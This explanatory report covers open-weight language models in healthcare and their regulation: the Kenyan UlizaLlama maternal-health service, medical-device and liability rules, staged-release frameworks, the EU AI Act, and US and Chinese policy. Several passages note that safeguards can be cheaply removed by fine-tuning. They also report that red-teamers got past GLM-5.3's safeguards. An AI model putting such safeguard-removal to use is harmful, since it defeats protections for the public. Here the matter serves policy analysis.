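Jacaranda Health, a Kenyan nonprofit, runs PROMPTS, a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. Nurses enrol women at public clinics, who can then send questions in English or Swahili. Jacaranda built a model called UlizaLlama to answer these questions. According to AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud business, Jacaranda took Meta's Llama 3, taught it Swahili, and then trained it on more than a million health questions and answers.

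According to AWS, PROMPTS receives 10,000 to 12,000 questions a day and the model can answer 70% of them, mostly routine ones about topics like diet and exercise. *Technology in support of maternity* (Alramamneh) reports Jacaranda's estimate that the system makes errors in 30% of cases. A human takes over if the mother is dissatisfied with a reply. In the 7% of cases where the system detects a danger sign, such as bleeding or reduced movement of the baby, it schedules a call from one of 13 staff, who include nurses and nutritionists.

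This human check is essential, but the staff seem stretched. At 10,000 questions a day, 7% would be 700 calls, or more than 50 for each member of staff, even if all 13 worked every day. A mother may also be satisfied with a wrong answer. Neither account includes the most important figure, the share of real emergencies that the system misses.

The best study of PROMPTS predates its use of a language model. Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*, randomly assigned 40 health facilities to offer the service or not, and followed 6,139 women in 2021 and 2022. Women at facilities that offered it did slightly better on five of six measures, including knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care. The gains were 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The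 service had no significant effect on the sixth measure, seeking care for danger signs. The trial was too small to detect changes in health, and the women reported their own behaviour.

At the time, PROMPTS used an earlier AI system to sort messages and send automated guidance. Context reported in June 2024 that its replies were still pre-written. The trial therefore supports the messaging service but cannot show whether UlizaLlama improved it. Later claims also need care, because AWS credits PROMPTS with a 20% rise in prenatal visits, while *Jacaranda Health*, a profile by the Mulago Foundation, one of its funders, reports a 20% rise in postnatal visits. The foundation puts the cost of PROMPTS at about $2.50 per mother and says that Jacaranda needs stronger evidence on mortality.

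Jacaranda seems to have chosen an open model more for language than for privacy. UlizaLlama runs on Amazon's cloud, although Jacaranda Health says other organisations can host it on their own servers. Access to the weights let Jacaranda train Llama extensively in a language that large developers had neglected, and publish the result for others to adapt. It has since released a version that also covers Hausa, Yoruba, Xhosa and Zulu, under a licence that forbids commercial use. In March 2026, eHealth Africa (2026) announced the launch of PROMPTS in Kano, Nigeria, in Hausa and English, with a target of 25,000 mothers.

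### When a model becomes a medical device

In both the United States and the EU, software counts as a medical device if someone intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The same model weights can therefore count as a medical device in one hospital but not in another that uses them as an ordinary chatbot.

American law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the exemption in guidance it revised in January 2026. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, advise a health professional rather than a patient, and let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. A tool that drafts discharge summaries for a doctor to correct will usually not be regulated as a device, but one that reads X-rays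 will be. A service that tells patients which symptoms are dangerous, as PROMPTS does, would probably not qualify for the exemption. The requirement for independent review is hard to apply to language models, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

Documentation software often falls outside FDA oversight, according to a Medical Economics summary of a JAMA report by Angus and others (2025). A tool that no regulator has reviewed could still injure a patient, for example by leaving an allergy out of a summary. Even when the FDA clears a device, it doesn't necessarily require proof that the device improves patients' health.

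The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter about advice. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an independent body must normally certify it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, the software falls into a higher class.

### Who answers for a modified model

Suppose a European hospital downloads Alibaba's Qwen, fine-tunes it to work out how far cancers have spread, and tells its doctors to use it for that. If Alibaba offered Qwen only as a general model, the hospital takes on the role of manufacturer because it supplied the medical purpose. The same can happen if a hospital buys a certified product and changes its purpose, or alters it in a way that could affect whether it meets the rules.

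A hospital in the EU may build a device for its own patients without outside certification only if it has a quality management system, documents the design, publishes a declaration, and reviews how the device performs in use. It must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs, and it may not pass the device to another legal entity. A system like Med-Go, which doctors at Shanghai's East Hospital developed, would probably break the last condition. China Daily reports that it has spread to 46 community health centres and more than 30 other hospitals.

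American rules are less clear about in-house models. Licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for their own practice do not have to register with the FDA, but it is uncertain how far this exemption covers a large hospital that fine-tunes a language model. In China, Jiang and colleagues found that the rules on generative AI focus on the companies that supply the technology and place few direct duties on hospitals. They recommend making hospitals accountable for testing their models and reporting the results.

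The World Health Organization's guidance on large multi-modal models, first published in 2024, divides responsibility among the developer who trains a model, the provider who adapts it or builds a service on it, and the deployer who uses it in care. With a closed medical product, these are often three organisations, each of which risks losses if the product fails. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model is both provider and deployer, and the developer's licence typically disclaims all warranties. An injured patient would therefore usually seek compensation from the hospital and the doctor first.

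The hospital is also responsible for corrections. The maker of a certified device has to monitor it, report serious incidents and fix or recall faulty versions. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for downloaded copies, so the hospital has to check for better versions. Installing one can take more work than a normal software update, because the hospital will usually have to retrain any LoRA adapter for the new weights and repeat its tests.

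### Checks that pass from the vendor to the hospital

A hospital that runs its own model has to do, or pay someone to do, much of what a medical software company would otherwise handle:

- **Purpose.** Write down what staff may use the model for, decide whether this makes it a medical device, and name the person responsible for it.
- **Source.** Verify that the weights are the developer's own, and check that the licence allows the intended use.
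- **Testing before use.** Try the model on the hospital's own records, in the language its staff use. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* offers a framework for this, which its researchers tried with six open models and seven tasks on French-language records from a Swiss hospital.
- **Security.** Require a login, keep the server off the public internet, limit who can read the logs and delete them on a schedule.
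- **Supervision.** Give clinicians enough time to check the model's work, and regularly compare a sample of its notes with the full records. Doctors who have seen a hundred good summaries may stop reading the next one closely.
- **Changes.** Repeat the tests after any change to the weights, the instructions or the inference program, and keep the previous version in case the new one does worse.
- **Failures.** Give staff an easy way to report errors, trace which patients a fault may have affected, and make sure the ward can work without the model.

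A large university hospital may be able to do all this, but a small clinic probably can't. The clinic could share a server and a technical team with other clinics, though it would need a privacy agreement with whoever runs the server.

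## Release policies and laws

A hospital that runs its own copy of a model takes over duties that a vendor would otherwise have. Open weights also complicate rules against misuse, because most of these rules assume that someone still controls the product. Rules for open weights therefore have to take effect before release, or apply to someone other than the developer afterwards. Developers' own policies and the EU's AI Act mostly take effect before release. American states mainly require large developers to disclose how they manage risk, and no country covered here bans publishing weights outright.

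### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Concordia AI and Z.ai published their Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework in November 2026. It is voluntary, and it covers only models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the best available. Tse and colleagues ask developers to judge four things together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and how people will run the model and who will be watching
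- the threat source, which can be anyone from an ordinary user with a published jailbreak to a group with resources like the developer's own
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model could do after a skilled attacker had removed its safeguards and trained it further
- societal resilience, or how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by repairing software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA

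The first three determine how much danger a release creates, and the fourth determines how much of that danger society can absorb. A model that is too dangerous to publish this year could therefore be acceptable next year.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The developer of a closed model can judge the system as it will run, with filters and monitoring, while the developer of an open model has to judge the worst version anyone could make from the weights. The developer of an open model also can't choose who uses it, and different groups of users help one another. For example, a professional team can strip out the safeguards and publish the result, which people with no special skill can then download.

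The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions, so the developer publishes the weights with ordinary documentation. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or delays the release, for instance by giving access only to vetted researchers or offering an API while deciding about the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't withdraw it, and only others, such as hosting companies and defenders, can still take measures.

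This reasoning is sound, but the framework is hard to apply. Its red lines come from a companion document for all frontier models, and Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the thresholds for open models should be. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each dimension, so two honest developers could put the same model in different zones. Resilience is especially hard to apply because published weights reach every country at once, including those least able to defend themselves, so a developer can't rely on its own country's defences.

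The framework also asks developers to review periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as their example of a staged release. Z.ai helped write the framework and released the model about three months before the framework came out, so the example is an illustration chosen by an interested party, not a test of the method.

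Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, and the model's ability to exploit those flaws grew faster than the company expected. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. Other customers could use the model through subscriptions and an API, but eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai reserved the most sensitive exploit functions for vetted partners. Z.ai released the weights in the last week of August.

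Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. The delay is a useful precedent, and it gives defenders time to use the model before the weights are released. Z.ai's public ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel.

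But two weeks is very little time for the users of 269 projects to install fixes, and the limits on exploit functions became ineffective once anyone could download the model. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the published weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement.

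Outsiders also can't easily tell what Z.ai learned from the delay. Its model card gives detailed benchmark scores and methods but no results from the safety evaluation. Anthropic later got past the model's safeguards in most of its attempts. Without knowing what Z.ai tested, or which result would have stopped the release, outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation informed the decision to release the model or Z.ai had already planned to release it after a pause.

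The licence adds one control that continues after release. Blanco describes the licence as nearly identical to the permissive MIT licence, except that a company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model as a service. Z.ai decides what the review involves. The condition affects hardly any companies except the largest cloud providers. It doesn't apply to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an ordinary MIT licence and had almost five times as many downloads by 2 September.

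### Other plans for staged release

The American company Thinking Machines, which publishes the Inkling models, set out its policy in July 2026 in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company says a developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. The developer might start with an API for a few users, open the API to the public with monitoring, let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's computers, and finally publish the weights. It could also stop at any stage.

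Hosted fine-tuning is a compromise in which customers adapt the model with their own data and training methods, while the company keeps the weights and can close a customer's account. This gives a law firm much of what it wants from an open model, but doesn't help a hospital that must keep its notes on site. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to favour this approach.

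Before releasing Inkling, Thinking Machines had four outside organisations test it, and trained copies of the model to comply with harmful requests. The altered copies did not give more help with weapons or hacking tasks than existing open models, so the company published the weights. Testing altered copies gives better evidence than testing refusals alone, but the baseline for comparison rises with every release. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier. It has not yet said what evidence should be required to move a model from one stage to the next, or what should prevent the move.

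Both companies leave the final decision to the developer. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants outsiders to set the standard. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Anthropic had warned that Claude Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek had published an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company's caution achieves little if another publishes a similar model. It doesn't prove that R1 was unsafe, because these benchmarks don't measure danger.

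Özcan and colleagues propose that government safety institutes develop tests and thresholds with experts in fields such as biology. Most models would remain free to download. For models above a threshold, only verified researchers could download the weights, much as approved scientists can get medical data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment in a closed environment without receiving a copy. They accept that some future models might never be safe to publish.

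The leak of the first Llama suggests that the verified-download tier is the weakest part of this plan. Once a model leaks, anyone can copy it. The closed environment is safer because the model files never leave it, but researchers then depend on the developer to keep it running.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act places duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. As a rule of thumb, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its provider, usually the developer, must:

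1. keep technical documentation for the authorities
2. give documentation to companies that build on the model
3. have a policy for complying with copyright law
4. publish a summary of the training content
5. appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere

Open-source developers can be exempt from the first, second and fifth duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the exemption from documentation requires a licence that allows people to use, change and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and can't charge for it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that requiring payment for commercial use ends the exemption, and that collecting users' personal data usually does too.

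The exemption does not require the developer to publish the training data, so it is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition. It relieves the developer of only some obligations, because the copyright policy and the summary of training content are still compulsory.

A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model against attack, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the provider can't avoid the classification by arguing that its safeguards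 make the model safe. This rule particularly suits open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

Most of these duties can work because they apply before publication, when the developer still controls the model. After publication, protecting the model against theft has no purpose, and the developer can report an incident only if someone tells it what happened.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require changes. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For an open model, such an order could close the official download page but could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

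Enforcement also requires staff and money. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people do this work by 2030. The Commission says it will start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those fail.

### Modified versions under EU law

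Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes its legal provider only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines suggest treating a change as significant if it used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. Even then, the new provider of an ordinary model has to document only the changes and the new training data. Almost everyone who builds a custom model therefore avoids the full obligations of a provider.

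The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the modification is. Removing refusals takes very little training and can greatly increase the risk, while extensive training in Romansh might add none. The Commission calls its computing test "indicative", so it could still treat the person who removed the safeguards as a provider if it could identify them.

Under EU rules, a developer that clearly excludes the EU from distribution of its model is not the model's provider there. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the provider and takes on the developer's duties, even though it may know almost nothing about how the model was trained.

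### The United States

In 2023, US President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most advanced models to report safety information to the government. His order also led to a report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In July 2024, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights but might later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for specific risks and prepare to act. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

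That plan was weak because nobody settled when the waiting should end. Zhang notes that the NTIA and Britain's AISI both recognised release restrictions as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that neither country had a clear way to decide to use them.

By summer 2026, officials were considering sanctions and other measures against Chinese open models. These measures would depend on where a model came from or how its developer trained it, rather than on the results of a safety test. They would mainly bind American companies, which would have to stop using or hosting the model, while an attacker abroad would still have a working copy. Sanctions could still punish a developer for abusive distillation, but that is a separate aim from preventing misuse.

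Three proposals before Congress would let the government act before a model is released. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on release by requiring prior approval for advanced models. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for a model's unintended actions against other people. None was law in early December 2026.

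Approval before release would suit open weights better than almost any later control. However, officials might hold back useful models because they would be blamed for a disaster but not for delaying a cure. A deadline for each decision and a published reason for every refusal would help. Liability is harder to apply, since a court would have to decide whether a developer should pay for harm done by a version someone else had modified.

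Several states already have laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law neither exempts open-weight models nor forbids their release. Fine-tuning counts towards the total, but a person who adapts someone else's model is covered only if their own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

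New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that an Illinois law taking effect at the same time will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audits could be valuable for open models if auditors check the tests done before release, though an audit a year after release can improve only the next model.

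### Chinese guidance

China, where most of the leading open models come from, combines binding rules for services with voluntary guidance for releases. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they focus more on matters such as content control, intellectual property and users' rights than on tests for dangerous abilities.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gives more specific advice in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in September 2026. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, tell users about the risks and their own responsibilities, and list prohibited uses. This advice could help a careful company that downloads a model, but it gives nobody the power to stop a criminal from using one, and it doesn't set a capability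 level above which developers should withhold the weights.

Özcan and colleagues also say that the Chinese government might one day restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests. Such restrictions would affect foreign users more than any safety guidance has, because these users depend on Chinese companies for new models.

### Two cases

Suppose a European university fine-tunes the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 20 million tokens of medical text and publishes the result. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the original took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the fine-tuning takes 9.6 × 10¹⁷. The EU's threshold is a third of the original figure, or 2.4 × 10²³, so the university would have to do 250,000 times as much training to reach it. That would cost about $500,000 at $3 per GPU-hour, compared with $2 for the fine-tuning.

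Now suppose a company publishes a mixture-of-experts model with 3 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 100 billion, after training it on 40 trillion tokens. The rule for these models counts only the parameters that each token uses, which gives

6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10¹³ = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

and a computing bill of about $50 million. The company is well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's for a frontier model.

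| Policy or law | University's medical model | Company's frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI and Z.ai framework | Outside its scope | Tests of modified versions, then full, staged or no release |
| EU AI Act | No duties as a model provider | Notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and full documentation |
| California's SB 53 | None | None, because the training falls short of 10²⁶ operations |
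| MONITOR Act, if passed | Probably none | Approval before release, if it counts as advanced |
| Chinese guidance, if followed | A statement of risks and prohibited uses | The same |

The university's main expense would be staff time. Three days of checking the rules and writing documentation would cost $2,400 at $100 an hour, over a thousand times the price of the training run. Testing the model's refusals would also be sensible, though none of these rules requires it. If the university presented the model as a tool for diagnosing patients, medical device law would apply whatever the model's size, and certification would cost far more than everything else. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems in regulated products will not apply until August 2028.

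A small company that pretrained its own 8-billion-parameter model on the same scale as Llama would pass the 10²³ threshold, so it would need a copyright policy and a summary of its training content, even with a free licence. Two weeks of one person's time on these documents would cost $8,000, which is affordable for a company that has just spent over a million dollars on computing.

The frontier company can afford serious testing. Even a specialist biology collection like the one that reportedly cost more than $200,000 would add only 0.4% to its computing bill. The same test would be absurdly expensive for the university, which is a good argument for thresholds based on scale.

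Training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. GLM-5.3 is one of the best open models for hacking, but it could be below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and is very unlikely to reach California's. It uses 40 billion parameters per token, so its training would have to cover about 42 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold, nearly three times as much text as Llama 3.1's pretraining. The Commission could designate such a model because of its abilities, but it would have to act quickly, before people downloaded it.

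Release policies and laws would leave gaps in both cases. An anonymous user could remove the frontier model's refusals for perhaps tens of dollars, while the EU's test for modifiers would apply only to changes costing about $17 million or more. A foreign developer with no European business could ignore a fine. Even if the company obeyed every rule and withheld its model, a rival in another country could publish a similar one.

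### Regulating use, hosts or computing power instead

Because of these gaps, some people argue that governments should regulate something other than release. The simplest alternative is to regulate what people do with a model. Hacking is already illegal whatever software the hacker uses, and medical device law already applies to a hospital that uses a model for diagnosis. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Such rules don't restrict harmless users, and they work well on organisations that can be inspected and fined, but poorly on criminals whom the police can't identify. A prosecution after a biological attack would also come too late to prevent the harm.

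Hosting platforms are easier to find. Tse and colleagues consider these platforms and the companies that deploy models the main remaining places for customer checks and monitoring after release. A government could require companies that run powerful models to verify customers and watch for abuse, and require sites that distribute weights to remove versions advertised as having no safeguards. These requirements would affect many people, because few can run a model with trillions of parameters themselves. The EU's guidelines place a provider's duties on the person who uploads a model rather than the site that stores it, so requiring sites to remove models would need further rules.

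A rule for the largest hosts that exempted small sites and small models would still make casual misuse harder, even if some users moved to a less careful host or shared the files directly. By early September, other people had published several compressed copies of GLM-5.3, and Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, so checks would have to be largely automatic. Filters at hosting companies could also block defenders, as closed services did during Hugging Face's security incident.

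Controls on computing power take effect long before a model is released. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in large data centres, which governments can count far more easily than downloads. Amodei's proposal to keep advanced chips out of China is one example. It might slow the development of dangerous models, but it would also slow the development of the cheap, useful models that researchers and small companies now rely on.

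Chip controls are also less effective once a capable base model is public. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of its improvement, including in its ability to exploit software, came from post-training. A government that monitored only new pretraining runs would have missed this improvement. The developer documents how to run GLM-5.3 on Huawei's Ascend chips.
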